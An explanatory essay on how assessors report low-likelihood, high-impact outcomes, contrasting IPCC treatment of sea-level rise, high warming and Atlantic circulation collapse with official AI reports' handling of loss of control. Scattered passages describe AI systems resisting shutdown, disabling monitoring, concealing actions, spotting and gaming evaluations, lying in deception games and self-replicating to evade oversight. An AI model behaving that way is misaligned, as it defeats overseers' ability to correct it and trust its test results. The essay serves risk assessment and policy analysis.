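# Low-Likelihood, High-Impact AI Outcomes in Evidence-Based Assessments

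## What low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes are and why they are hard to assess

A low-likelihood, high-impact outcome is one that would have very severe consequences but that experts judge improbable or outside the range they assess as likely. Climate scientists use the term for events such as rapid ice-sheet collapse. For artificial intelligence (AI), the leading example is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly.

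Full loss of control over AI has never happened, so there is no record from which to calculate its frequency. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a field divided over whether it could end in human extinction. Some researchers find this plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised concerns about loss of control in the early decades of computing.

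The people who write assessments, which are reports in which appointed experts review the existing evidence on a subject for governments, face this difficulty. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, has the longest experience with low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes. The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and draws on more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly established in 2025, published a preliminary report in July 2026, and the United Nations (2026) expects a first comprehensive report from its 40 members in 2027. The UK government, which hosted the Bletchley summit, published its own papers on the risks of advanced AI in 2023. Yoshua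 Bengio chairs the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups would be.

### Why a clean record settles so little

Assessors can estimate the probability of a recurring disaster from how often it has happened. If a river has flooded five times in a century, hydrologists can put the yearly chance of a flood at roughly one in twenty, and a longer record improves the estimate.

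No loss of control has been recorded, but a few years without one are very weak evidence about its probability. If each of the four years since ChatGPT came out in late 2022 is treated as one trial, and the chance of loss of control in any year is p, then the chance of four years without it is (1 − p)⁴. Statisticians conventionally reject values of p that would make the observed record less than 5% likely, which here rules out only those above about 0.53. The record is consistent with a yearly chance of 20% and with one of one in a million.

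Even that is too generous, because it treats the four years as alike. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks become three to eight times as long in a year. Using evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues concluded that the systems of that time lacked the capabilities for loss of control. Their conclusion may have been right, but it would need to be checked again before anyone applied it to systems a year later.

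Testing systems before release fills only some of the gap. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. Access to test data is also limited. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, developers largely design the safety evaluations of their own systems, and government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share.

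### Likelihood and confidence

Likelihood is how probable experts judge an outcome to be, while confidence is how good the evidence behind a judgement is and how much experts agree on it. The glossary in the IPCC's *Annex VII* (2021) has a separate entry for each, and the discussion that follows relies on this distinction.

A raffle illustrates the difference between likelihood and confidence. Someone who holds one of 1,000 tickets has a 0.1% chance of winning, and confidence in that figure is very high because anyone can count the tickets. If the organisers do not disclose how many tickets they sold, the holder may still guess, perhaps correctly, that the chance is small, but the evidence is thin and two sensible people could disagree. The estimated likelihood is still low, but confidence in it is far lower.

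The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) warns against reading confidence as a probability. In an AI assessment, a reader who sees "low confidence" next to a statement about loss of control may take it to mean "probably will not happen", when the assessors meant only that they had little evidence.

### What "low-likelihood" can mean

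People use "low-likelihood" for three different states of knowledge, and an assessor who does not keep them apart will mislead somebody.

Some outcomes are known to be improbable because the evidence supports a small probability, as with the one ticket in 1,000. Similarly, the IPCC assesses equilibrium climate sensitivity, the long-run warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide, as very likely to be between 2°C and 5°C. The IPCC uses "very likely" to mean a probability of at least 90%, so values outside that range have a combined probability of at most 10%, and the IPCC labels them low-likelihood.

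An outcome's likelihood is unknown when the evidence does not support any probability, high or low, as in a raffle where the number of tickets sold is secret. Describing such an outcome as "fifty-fifty" is a mistake. Mastrandrea and colleagues explicitly tell authors not to use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge, because the phrase stands for a probability of 33 to 66%, which is a substantive claim. Writing "unlikely" by default is the same mistake, and probably a more common one, because a severe outcome that has never occurred feels unlikely.

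A likelihood is disputed when experts give probabilities that are far apart. Suppose one raffle clerk is sure they sold 20 tickets and another is sure they sold 20,000. A single ticket's chance of winning is then either 5% or 0.005%. The average is about 2.5%, which neither clerk believes. Reporting only the average would hide the fact that one clerk is badly wrong and that somebody should check the ticket stubs.

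*Annex I* (Reisinger, Cammarano and colleagues, 2023), the glossary of the IPCC's latest synthesis report, defines low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes to include those whose probability is "low or not well known". An outcome can therefore carry the label without anyone having established that it is improbable. Loss of control is one example. Bengio and colleagues call it a risk with "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity", and they report that some experts consider it implausible while others think it likely enough to deserve attention. No existing evidence can settle this disagreement, so calling the outcome simply "unlikely" would be unjustified.

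Low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes are hard to assess under deep uncertainty, where experts cannot agree on the right model of a system or on the probabilities of its outcomes. The disagreement about the model makes the uncertainty deep. Two clerks who disagree about the odds in a raffle can settle the matter by counting the stubs, because they agree on how raffles work. According to Bengio and colleagues, researchers who disagree about loss of control differ over what future AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. One side may see a reassuring test result as evidence of safety, while the other may see it as evidence that the system recognised the test. Mastrandrea and colleagues add that experts tend to underestimate this kind of uncertainty, which comes from incomplete understanding or competing conceptual frameworks.

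### Forecasts, scenarios and storylines

Forecasts, scenarios and storylines are easy to confuse. A forecast is an estimate of what will happen, usually with probabilities attached. A scenario is a plausible description of how the future may develop, based on a consistent set of assumptions; Reisinger and colleagues stress that scenarios are neither predictions nor forecasts. A storyline is a physically or causally consistent account of how one outcome could come about, with no probability assigned.

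The 2026 safety report contains both of the more familiar forms, forecasts and scenarios. It includes forecasts of AI capabilities developed with the Forecasting Research Institute, and four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) for progress up to 2030, ranging from stagnation to acceleration. It would be a mistake to treat the acceleration scenario as a forecast or to ignore it because it has no assigned probability.

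A storyline is narrower than a scenario. It starts from an outcome that matters and sets out the conditions that would have to hold for it to happen. It suits outcomes of unknown likelihood because experts can examine and debate each condition without settling the overall probability.

### Active and passive loss of control

"Loss of control" itself has two forms, and the evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

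In active loss of control, AI systems undermine human control, for example by disabling monitoring, concealing what they do or resisting shutdown. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for it. The systems must have sufficient capabilities and a propensity to use them against human control, and people must deploy them in settings that give them access and opportunity. The propensity could come from a person who designs or instructs a system to escape control, out of malice or a belief that less human control would be better. The more common concern is misalignment, a system's tendency to behave in ways that conflict with what its developers, its users or society intended.

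In passive loss of control, people come to rely on AI for so many decisions and social functions that they gradually lose control, without any system having resisted them. The relevant evidence is about humans. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants did an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if doing so took extra effort. Some researchers argue that weaker decision-making skills across a society could impair people's ability to oversee AI in critical sectors. The safety report describes this step from individual habits to society as a whole as highly speculative.

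The passive form also has no obvious date on which it occurs. The IPCC renamed its glossary entry from low-likelihood, high impact "events" to "outcomes" for consistency across its reports. The newer word suits AI better too, because a gradual handover of decisions to AI would never show up as an event.

### Omission and overstatement

Assessors can err by omission, leaving a severe outcome out of the assessment or its summary because nobody can quantify it. They can also err by overstatement, presenting a possible outcome as expected or as better supported than it is.

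If assessors include only measured harms, they will almost automatically leave out low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes. They could include AI-generated abuse imagery, since the UN panel reports that the Internet Watch Foundation assessed more than 8,000 AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025. They could not include loss of control, however grave it might be, because it could be measured only once the catastrophe that governments wanted warning of had happened. A minister who finds nothing about loss of control in the assessment cannot tell whether the assessors examined it and dismissed it or merely had no measurement to report.

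The missing outcomes matter because they can be severe, and risk depends on consequence as well as probability. Mastrandrea and colleagues encourage IPCC authors to describe the tails of a distribution, its improbable extremes, with numbers where possible and in words where not. They point out that improbable outcomes can have significant impacts, particularly where they are large, long-lasting, widespread or irreversible. The worst versions of loss of control would have all four of these characteristics.

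The opposite rule, under which assessors admit any conceivable outcome, produces overstatement. People have imagined dozens of ways AI could destroy civilisation, and readers can't tell from a list of them which include steps that have been observed and which are invented. When an official report puts a page on extinction between pages on fraud and cyberattacks, extinction also looks as well supported as the other two risks. Careful wording only partly solves this. Mastrandrea and colleagues cite evidence that readers may interpret a likelihood term differently depending on how bad the consequences seem, so "unlikely" may suggest one probability for a software fault and another for extinction, whatever the assessors intended.

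Mastrandrea and colleagues remind authors that they can frame a finding to minimise either false positives or false negatives, with a trade-off in what the finding emphasises. Assessors face a similar trade-off when deciding which outcomes to include, since making the rule for inclusion stricter or looser reduces one error but increases the other. A better option is to change the rule and include an outcome if there is a coherent causal account of it and evidence bears on at least one step in that account. This test still calls for judgement, and two panels could apply it differently. But it excludes scenarios with no more support than a film plot, without requiring that a catastrophe has already happened.

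### The evidence dilemma

Governments face another form of the same problem. If they act early, they risk bad policy, and if they wait for conclusive evidence, they risk acting too late. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. The UN panel also uses the term but emphasizes the risk of acting too late, since evidence lags behind the pace of AI development and may arrive only after the moment for decision has passed. Bengio and colleagues also include the risk that early interventions will be ineffective or harmful, which a reader of only the UN panel's wording could overlook.

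How to respond to the dilemma is a policy question, but assessors can prejudge it without meaning to. They in effect advise policymakers to wait if they omit loss of control, or to hurry if they overstate it. If they describe the outcome honestly and say that its probability is unknown, they leave the choice to the people accountable for it.

The IPCC's way of reporting warming and sea-level rise beyond its likely ranges is the natural model for assessing such outcomes in AI, and the AI assessments since 2023 show how far assessors have followed it. An assessor first chooses the outcomes and writes a storyline for each, then gathers indirect evidence, states the likelihood or says it is unknown, and writes the finding. The finding then goes to decision-makers, who have to decide, without a probability, whether to act.

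## How the IPCC reports warming and sea-level rise beyond its likely ranges

The IPCC's current method owes much to the misreading of its 2007 sea-level projection. The numbers were defensible, and the report stated openly what they left out, but many readers still thought the IPCC had set an upper limit on sea-level rise, and a lower one than before.

### The sea-level range of 2007

In its fourth assessment, the IPCC (2007) projected that sea level would be 0.18 to 0.59 metres higher in the 2090s than in 1980–1999. The lower figure is the bottom of the range for the lowest-emissions scenario, and the upper figure is the top of the range for the most fossil-intensive one. The figures appeared under the heading "model-based range excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow".

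Ice sheets can lose ice by melting at the surface, which the models of the time could simulate. They can also lose it by sliding faster into the sea, which nobody could yet model properly. This can happen, for instance, when a floating ice shelf that was holding back glaciers breaks up.

The climate scientist Stefan Rahmstorf, who sat in the German delegation when governments negotiated the summary, broke the range into its components on the blog RealClimate (2007). For the highest-emissions scenario, the best estimates were 28 centimetres from the expansion of warming seawater, 12 from mountain glaciers, and minus 3 from the surface of the ice sheets, because the models projected that extra snow on Antarctica would outweigh melting in Greenland. Faster ice flow added 3 centimetres, on the assumption that the rate of flow observed between 1993 and 2003 would continue until the 2090s. The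 total is 40 centimetres, with no net contribution from Greenland and Antarctica, although Greenland alone holds enough ice to raise the sea by about 7 metres.

The IPCC disclosed the gap in the text beside the table, where it wrote that the upper ends of the ranges would rise by 0.1 to 0.2 metres if ice flow increased in step with temperature. It also described the unknown likelihood well, writing that "larger values cannot be excluded" and that it understood the process too poorly to give a likelihood, a best estimate or an upper bound.

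The press mostly reported the table. According to RealClimate, some articles said the IPCC had cut its upper estimate of sea-level rise from 88 centimetres to 59, and others said to 43. The comparison was faulty because only the 88 centimetres, from the previous report, included an allowance for uncertain ice behaviour. The two figures also referred to slightly different years and to confidence intervals of different widths. Rahmstorf thought a rise of more than a metre could by no means be ruled out.

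He also objected to how the IPCC had built the range. It included 3 centimetres for ice flow, which had no proper error estimate for the future, although the range's other parts did. The German delegation proposed removing the 3 centimetres from the table and explaining in the text that ice flow would add that much at the recent rate but could add 10, 20 or more. The proposal found no support, partly because the IPCC authors could not recalculate the numbers quickly enough.

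Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007), in *The Limits of Consensus*, made the broader criticism that the IPCC's emphasis on consensus had focused attention on expected outcomes, and that policymakers then anchored on the numbers given for them. In passages reprinted in Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus*, they complained that caveats in the chapters were "often cryptic or lost entirely" in the summaries. The previous assessment's summary had given a figure for how much the West Antarctic Ice Sheet might add to sea level in later centuries, but the 2007 summary did not mention the ice sheet, which contains enough ice to raise sea level by about 5 metres.

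Oppenheimer and colleagues argued that the lack of a model did not excuse the IPCC, which could have drawn on observations or on expert elicitation, in which specialists answer structured questions about how probable they think an outcome is. Glaciologists had already seen the process early in 2002, when a large section of the Larsen B ice shelf on the Antarctic Peninsula disintegrated within about five weeks and the glaciers behind it sped up. Oppenheimer and colleagues also recalled that scientists projecting ozone loss from 1974 onward relied on the chemistry of gases. Most researchers discounted certain other reactions, and nearly all simulations left them out, but those reactions turned out to explain the ozone hole reported over Antarctica in 1985.

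The letter *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008) replied that the article contained "several misleading statements" and disputed its suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led the IPCC to understate the risk. The warning was in the report's text, and a chapter figure in IPCC (2007) showed the possible contribution from faster ice discharge separately, with a note that the IPCC could not assess its likelihood. The press coverage still supports the worry about anchoring, at least for newspapers, but it is harder to establish what ministers believed.

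The climate scientist James Hansen (2007) attributed the problem more to scientists' habitual caution than to procedure. He thought this caution was dangerous in the case of ice sheets because it might "lock in future disasters". Consensus and caution would both lead to the same omission, and wording the caveat better would not correct either of them.

### The high-warming storyline of 2021

The IPCC had changed its approach by its sixth assessment. In the technical summary of the 2021 report, it acknowledges that its earlier reports were largely limited to the very likely range of future warming. It adds that a full risk assessment must also consider unlikely but possible changes, because they may carry the highest risks.

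The storyline starts from an equilibrium climate sensitivity above 5°C, the top of the very likely range. The IPCC labels such values "low-likelihood, high warming".

The IPCC names four conditions for the sensitivity to exceed 5°C. The first two are alternatives, but they could also occur together.

One is that aerosols, the fine particles from burning fuel and other sources, cooled the planet strongly in the past. Aerosols reflect sunlight and so mask part of the warming from greenhouse gases. The IPCC estimates that in 2019 they offset about 1.1 watts per square metre, with a range of 0.4 to 1.7, which left a net human influence of 2.72. If the true offset were 1.7, the net influence would be only 2.12. The warming that people have measured would then have come from a smaller push, and the climate would be roughly 28% more sensitive than it seemed. (This rough sum ignores the heat still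 going into the ocean, among other things.)

The alternative is a change in the pattern of sea-surface warming. How much heat escapes to space depends partly on which parts of the ocean warm, so a shift in the pattern could make feedbacks amplify future warming more than they amplified past warming. In that case too, the historical record would make the climate look less sensitive than it is.

In addition to one or both of these, clouds would have to amplify warming strongly, and the reconstructions of ancient climates that scientists use to check sensitivity would have to be substantially biased. The IPCC judges each condition unlikely (at most 33% probability) or very unlikely (at most 10%), but rules none of them out.

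The conditions amount to a list of ways the reassuring evidence could be wrong. Measured warming points to a moderate sensitivity unless aerosols or ocean patterns have distorted it, and ancient climates point the same way unless the reconstructions are biased. A sceptic can therefore say which condition they find implausible, and readers can see which part of the argument a new study of clouds affects. The IPCC does not multiply the four judgements into a single probability, which would require knowing how far the conditions depend on one another.

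The IPCC then had to describe such a world, using climate models that it did not trust as forecasts. Research centres around the world run their models through the same experiments in the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, now in its sixth phase. Several of the latest models project more warming than the IPCC's very likely range allows. These models raise the average, so for its central projection the IPCC scaled the average of all the models to match its own best estimate of warming.

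The IPCC kept the hot models for the storyline, explaining that they can help explore risks "even in the absence of a quantitative assessment of likelihood". A model that is probably too sensitive can still give a physically consistent picture of where the land would dry out and how fast the Arctic would warm if the real climate were that sensitive.

The IPCC mapped warming in 2081–2100 under a low-emissions scenario and a very high-emissions scenario, with three maps for each. The first map shows the scaled average of all the models, the second shows the average of the five models closest to the top of the very likely range, and the third shows the average of five models that exceed that range.

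Under low emissions, the high-warming models project 2°C to 3°C of warming relative to the present over much of Eurasia and North America, about 40% more than the best estimate, and more than 4°C over the Arctic. Under very high emissions, they project more than 6°C of warming over parts of the Amazon and most land outside the tropics. The Arctic warms by more than 10°C, about 30% more than the best estimate.

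The low-emissions result is probably the more useful one for a government. The IPCC points out that, under the storyline, warming would reach 2.5°C or more even if the world kept to a carbon budget that would likely limit it to 2°C. A minister who reads only the central projection might think that meeting the budget is enough to stay within 2°C.

These maps have limits. A model may project too much warming because it gets clouds wrong, in which case it could also put the warming in the wrong places. Averaging five models smooths out the local extremes in each. Rainfall depends on air circulation as well as temperature, so the IPCC cautions that the hottest projections do not necessarily show the largest changes in rainfall. Someone planning for drought therefore cannot assume that the hottest models cover the worst case.

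### The low-confidence curve for sea level

For sea level, by contrast, the IPCC's likely ranges now include only processes that it can project with at least medium confidence. These ranges cover the middle two-thirds of the projections. The IPCC reports poorly understood ice processes separately.

The likely ranges leave out two processes that might cause parts of the Antarctic ice sheet to collapse. In marine ice sheet instability, the edge of an ice sheet retreats over ground that slopes down inland. As the edge reaches thicker ice, the ice flows out faster, which causes further retreat. In marine ice cliff instability, the loss of a floating ice shelf exposes a cliff too tall to bear its own weight, which falls and exposes another. The likely ranges also leave out an early break-up of ice shelves and a faster loss of ice from Greenland than the models project.

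The figures below come from the IPCC and give the rise in global sea level relative to 1995–2014.

| | By 2100 | By 2150 |
|---|---|---|
| Very low emissions, likely range | 0.28–0.55 m | 0.4–0.9 m |
| Very high emissions, likely range | 0.63–1.01 m | 1.0–1.9 m |
| Very high emissions, with the low-confidence ice processes | More than 1 m on top of the projected rise | Up to about 5 m |

The IPCC draws the low-confidence projections as dotted and dashed lines on the same graph as the likely ranges, so readers will almost always see both. In 2007 it gave the equivalent information in a sentence of text. The lines come partly from structured expert judgement, the kind of source that Oppenheimer and colleagues had said was available all along. Separating these projections from the likely ranges is close to what the German delegation had requested fourteen years earlier, when it wanted the unreliable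 ice-flow term removed from the table.

The likely range has also changed. In 2007 Rahmstorf could offer a rise of one metre only as his personal view of what could not be ruled out. One metre is now the upper end of the likely range for very high emissions, although the two reports use different baselines, end dates and scenarios, so subtracting one figure from the other would be misleading.

The dotted line marks the 83rd percentile of the low-confidence projections of sea-level rise and the dashed line the 95th, and by 2150 they reach 4.8 and 5.4 metres. These percentiles describe the spread of results from particular methods in which the IPCC has low confidence, so they don't imply a 5% chance of more than 5.4 metres. The projections also assume very high emissions, from a scenario that readers have often mistaken for a forecast. The sea could rise by about 5 metres by 2150 if emissions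 were very high and the poorly understood processes all went badly, but the IPCC cannot attach a probability to this.

Some of the uncertainty is easier to handle when the IPCC estimates when the sea will reach a given height, instead of how high it will be in a given year. Counting only the better-understood processes, the IPCC finds that sea-level rise is likely to pass half a metre between about 2070 and 2090 under very high emissions, and between about 2080 and 2170 under low emissions. Since the rise is likely to pass half a metre in both cases, a city can start planning a sea wall without settling how high the water will be in 2100.

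### Collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation

The Atlantic overturning circulation carries warm surface water north and returns cold water south at depth. In 2007 the IPCC judged a large abrupt transition in the circulation this century "very unlikely", meaning a probability of at most 10%. In 2021 the IPCC instead expressed medium confidence that the circulation would not collapse abruptly before 2100, although it considered some weakening very likely.

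The older statement gives a likelihood, but the newer one gives only a level of confidence. Readers cannot tell from "medium confidence" whether the IPCC thinks the probability of a collapse is 1% or 15%, or whether that probability has risen since 2007.

The IPCC still described the consequences of a collapse, which might follow an unexpected influx of meltwater from Greenland. A collapse would very likely cause abrupt shifts in regional weather and the water cycle. The tropical rain belt would move south, the African and Asian monsoons could weaken while those of the southern hemisphere strengthened, and Europe would become drier. Here "very likely" is the probability of these shifts if a collapse happens, not the probability of the collapse itself. Separating the two lets the IPCC be fairly definite about the consequences, which it understands better.

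It is unclear how far the medium-confidence judgment can be relied on. The World Meteorological Organization's *Earth system high-impact events, tipping points and their consequences* (2026) reports on a workshop that the IPCC and the World Climate Research Programme held in Paris in November 2025. It summarizes a talk by Thomas Frölicher, who said that the latest models project a weaker circulation this century, with collapse unlikely. He also said that the circulation collapsed repeatedly during and after past ice ages, and that direct measurements do not yet go back far enough to reveal a long-term trend.

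The participants also note in the same document that current Earth system models either leave out the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets or include them only in a limited way. The IPCC names meltwater from Greenland as the trigger for a collapse. The models whose results suggest that a collapse is unlikely therefore mostly cannot simulate the event most likely to trigger one, which makes their agreement with one another less reassuring.

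A storyline like this one can also be misused. Diana Ürge-Vorsatz, a vice-chair of the IPCC, warned at the workshop that climate deniers in Central and Eastern Europe might use it to argue against cutting emissions, because a collapse would cool the north.

### Ice sheets and terminology since 2021

In 2021 the IPCC traced the deep uncertainty in its ice-sheet storyline mainly to the West Antarctic Ice Sheet. At the Paris workshop, the ice researcher Ricarda Winkelmann described work suggesting that some basins in East Antarctica might also tip because of the speed of warming. The ice might have time to adjust if the same warming happened slowly. If that is right, a storyline has to specify how fast the world warms as well as by how much.

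According to WMO, Winkelmann also stressed that warming in the coming decades could commit the world to ice losses that take far longer to unfold. By the time the sea had risen noticeably, the losses would already be under way and impossible to stop on any human timescale.

This makes warning signs important. The classical ones are statistical indicators that a system is recovering more and more slowly from small disturbances. Winkelmann reported that these may not work for something as slow as an ice sheet, or for changes that the speed of warming sets off. The alternative is to look for physical precursors, which are observed events in which one link of a storyline occurs without the full outcome. For example, meltwater can force open cracks in an ice shelf, so researchers could track the periods when a shelf produces more meltwater than it would take to break it.

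These are notes on short talks at a meeting and carry much less weight than an IPCC assessment. They add mechanisms to the storyline and suggest what to monitor, but they give no probability or revised figure for 2100 or 2150. The participants listed how close the world is to its tipping points among the most uncertain or controversial questions. The World Climate Research Programme is preparing a fuller assessment with more than 75 authors.

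The workshop participants also agreed that "low likelihood" gives the false impression that the IPCC has assessed the likelihood and found it to be low. They proposed the term "high impact potential" events for those "whose probability is not well known" but whose impacts would be severe on a large scale. They debated "possible" and "plausible" before choosing "potential", which they hoped would not suggest a probability, and they advised against the acronym HIPE. They also specified that "events" should include slow changes such as permafrost thaw.

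The new definition fits ice-cliff collapse well, since nobody knows how likely that is, but it fits climate sensitivity above 5°C badly, because the IPCC has assessed that likelihood as low. Such an outcome would be left without a name, even though its consequences could be just as severe. This problem is smaller than the one the proposal solves, but using two terms might be better than replacing one with another.

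The workshop participants recommended that the IPCC make more use of methods it began using in 2021. WMO lists storylines that run from a physical change through its regional effects to food supplies, cities and possible responses, and maps that compare a world where a tipping point has been crossed with one where it has not. The seventh assessment will have a whole chapter on abrupt changes and low-likelihood, high-impact events, which were scattered across the previous report. The IPCC has not endorsed the workshop's advice, and the chapter's authors don't have to follow it. The IPCC's *Progress Reports* (2026) record that authors handed in their first chapter drafts in February 2026, so the old term may survive.

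### What carries over to AI

The IPCC reports its three examples differently because it knows much more about some than others. For high warming, it has well-tested physics, many models and records of past climates, so it can give a figure for the Arctic. For the Atlantic circulation, it has evidence of past collapses, but most models lack the trigger, so it describes the consequences of a collapse and gives no number for the collapse itself. For the ice cliffs, it has expert judgement and a poorly understood mechanism, so it gives a curve marked as low confidence.

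Loss of control over AI is even less well understood than the collapse of ice cliffs. No tested theory predicts how a system's tendency to resist its operators will change as developers make it more capable. Climate scientists can also study the last warm period between ice ages, when the sea was likely 5 to 10 metres higher than now, but AI researchers have no comparable past to study.

AI also has no ensemble of models in the IPCC's sense. Climate models simulate the climate, so running dozens of them gives dozens of attempts to calculate what it will do. Because AI models are themselves the systems being assessed, testing ten of them shows how those ten behaved in the tests, but it doesn't provide ten calculations of what a later system will do once companies and governments depend on it.

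A chart with a dashed line for the 95th percentile of loss of control would therefore imitate the sea-level graph without anything comparable to support it. Sea level is measured in metres, but loss of control has no comparable unit, so it is unclear what the vertical axis would show. The workshop's definition also assumes some certainty that the impacts would be severe. With AI, experts disagree about both the probability and the consequences, so an assessment has to describe uncertainty about both.

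AI assessments can use parts of the IPCC's approach that don't depend on physics. The 2007 episode showed that a caveat in the text does not stop readers from misreading a number in a table. If an AI assessment includes a chart of measured harms that leaves out loss of control, it should note the omission on the chart itself. Assessors can also identify the conditions for a high-impact outcome as the IPCC does, by asking how each piece of reassuring evidence could be wrong. If a system behaved well in testing, for example, one condition is that it recognised the test. They can then judge each condition separately, as the IPCC did with aerosols and clouds, and describe the outcome's consequences without first agreeing on its probability.

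Much as the IPCC reused the hot models, though more loosely, AI assessors could use an alarming result from one laboratory to show what a failure would look like even if they think the result is unrepresentative, provided they state clearly that it is an illustration and not an estimate. This is riskier than it was for the IPCC, which could say by how much its hot models exceeded the assessed range, because AI assessors usually have no such range to compare the result with.

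The IPCC's pace is a poor fit for AI. It took fourteen years to go from the sea-level table of 2007 to the low-confidence curve of 2021. Oppenheimer and colleagues had suggested supplementing the large assessments with short reports on particular dangers, written quickly by small groups and perhaps by competing teams. This approach may suit AI better than climate, since AI systems change within months and experts disagree about the basic mechanism.

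AI assessors have one advantage over climate scientists, who cannot melt Greenland to find out whether the Atlantic circulation stops. Researchers can put an AI system in a simulated office, tell it that it is about to be shut down, and watch what it does. They can repeat the experiment many times with small changes at little cost, but each version tests only one condition, in an artificial setting, on a system that may soon be obsolete.

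## How official AI assessments have treated loss of control since 2023

Official assessors have discussed loss of control in at least seven publications since October 2023 without giving their own probability for it in any of them. Some report the views of opposing groups of experts, some say they cannot rule it out, and some describe a scenario in which it nearly happens. These methods give readers quite different impressions of the risk, even when the assessors know much the same things about it.

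### The discussion paper for the Bletchley summit

In 2023 experts disagreed about whether loss of control belonged on a summit agenda, but the UK government still needed a paper that countries could discuss. That October it published *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI*, a discussion paper it has since retitled *Frontier AI*. The paper uses "frontier AI" to mean the most capable general-purpose models. Eight outside experts, including Bengio, commented on the paper, but the government said it represented neither their views nor government policy.

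The UK government's 2023 discussion paper *Capabilities and Risks from Frontier AI* covers loss of control last among the risks, after societal harms and misuse, in about three of some thirty pages. As examples of the passive form, in which people hand decisions over to AI, it cites recommendation algorithms that increased the consumption of extremist content and medical algorithms that misdiagnosed patients in the United States. Organisations kept handing decisions to such systems because they were cheaper or worked at least as well as people. The paper also argues that restoring human control costs more as production comes to depend more on AI.

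The UK government said that active loss of control would require an AI system with both a disposition to reduce human control and the ability to succeed despite countermeasures. As evidence of the disposition, it noted that researchers had often seen systems pursue unintended goals in the laboratory. It had only early signs of the ability. In one online study, 1,500 people wrote about a topic with help from a language model that favoured one side, and afterwards they agreed with the model considerably more often. Larger models also lied more persuasively in simple deception games. No system could copy itself and survive online unaided, but AI agents could do some of the tasks involved. The government judged that these abilities did not yet pose a significant risk.

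On the likelihood of loss of control, it reported only what others thought. Many experts considered the likelihood very low, while many were concerned that loss of control was a real possibility and could be permanent and catastrophic. Readers cannot tell which group is larger, or whether "very low" means one in a hundred or one in a million, a difference that matters a great deal when the outcome is a permanent catastrophe.

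The government ended the section by calling catastrophic loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk". Both adjectives are accurate, but ending the section with them suggests that the government had judged the risk remote, which it had not. It had reported that some researchers doubted anyone could assess how plausible such scenarios were, and that others expected loss of control by default if AI development continued on its current path.

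The paper is also lopsided in the other direction. It reports that some experts think AI will probably never have the necessary abilities, but it gives few of their reasons because, as the government wrote, it focused on evidence for risks.

### What the evidence cannot rule out

The Government Office for Science, which advises the UK government on scientific evidence, published *Future Risks of Frontier AI* (2023) in the same month, after consulting more than 50 experts. It concluded that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" that a future system could pose an existential threat if it were misaligned or inadequately controlled.

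An assessment needs a reason to include loss of control beyond the fact that it cannot be ruled out, because an assessment could include an alien invasion on the same grounds. Saying that loss of control cannot be ruled out is a fair description of ignorance, and it is nearly impossible to refute, because a critic would have to prove that no future system could ever escape human control.

In this paper, loss of control comes from three pathways that other researchers had proposed. In the first, a self-improving system pursues its goals in a way that harms people and avoids correction. In the second, a company gains such a technical edge that several critical systems come to depend on its model, and they then fail together. The third is overreliance, in which people become irreversibly dependent on systems they don't fully understand. The office also noted that a new capability creates a novel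 risk only if the strategies for managing it fail. A storyline about loss of control therefore has to cover the people and institutions in charge as well as the AI system.

The Government Office for Science also came close to naming signposts, the observations that would make assessors revise a judgement. Its experts described five abilities that could make an existential threat more likely:

- acting autonomously
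- evading shutdown or human oversight, for example by self-replication
- cooperating with other highly capable AI systems
- recognising its situation, such as whether it is in training or in use
- improving itself

The experts disagreed about when these abilities might appear but partly agreed that they were the riskiest. There were no universally agreed tests for them, so two governments could have observed the same system and disagreed about whether it had passed a signpost.

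The office's summary is more reassuring than its main text. The main text reports that many experts saw a very low likelihood and few plausible routes, while others worried that hypothetical future capabilities are hard to test independently. The summary repeats the first opinion, as "highly unlikely", and omits the concern about testing. Someone who read only the summary would see a judgment of likelihood that came from "many experts" and that the office had not adopted.

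The office considered it "almost certain" that frontier models would become more capable over the next few years, provided their developers kept access to data, computing power, funding and skills. A companion paper, the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025*, describes regulation as "highly likely" to be failing to anticipate future developments. Neither phrase comes with a numerical range like the IPCC's. However, the office used no likelihood term of its own for existential risk, which suggests that it regarded the likelihood as unknown, though it did not say so.

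The paper gave expert estimates of when artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, might arrive. These ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never. The paper warned that the estimates did not come from a representative sample, and that many of the experts who expected such systems soon had a commercial interest in them. Its acknowledgements include Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind. Opinions about loss of control call for similar caution, though it is not obvious which way they would be biased. A developer might exaggerate the power of its products to attract investors or play down their dangers to avoid regulation.

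### Scenarios without probabilities

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, published in April 2025, describes five scenarios for AI in 2030. The office began with five factors that were both important and uncertain, such as how capable AI would become and how far countries would cooperate. It gave each factor two extreme outcomes, which makes 32 combinations. It removed the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

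A scenario's inclusion in the final five therefore does not indicate how probable it is. The office had also left out new government interventions and avoided largely benign scenarios, because it wanted policymakers to test their plans against difficult futures. The number of bad outcomes among the scenarios reflects how the office chose them and is not evidence that AI will probably go badly.

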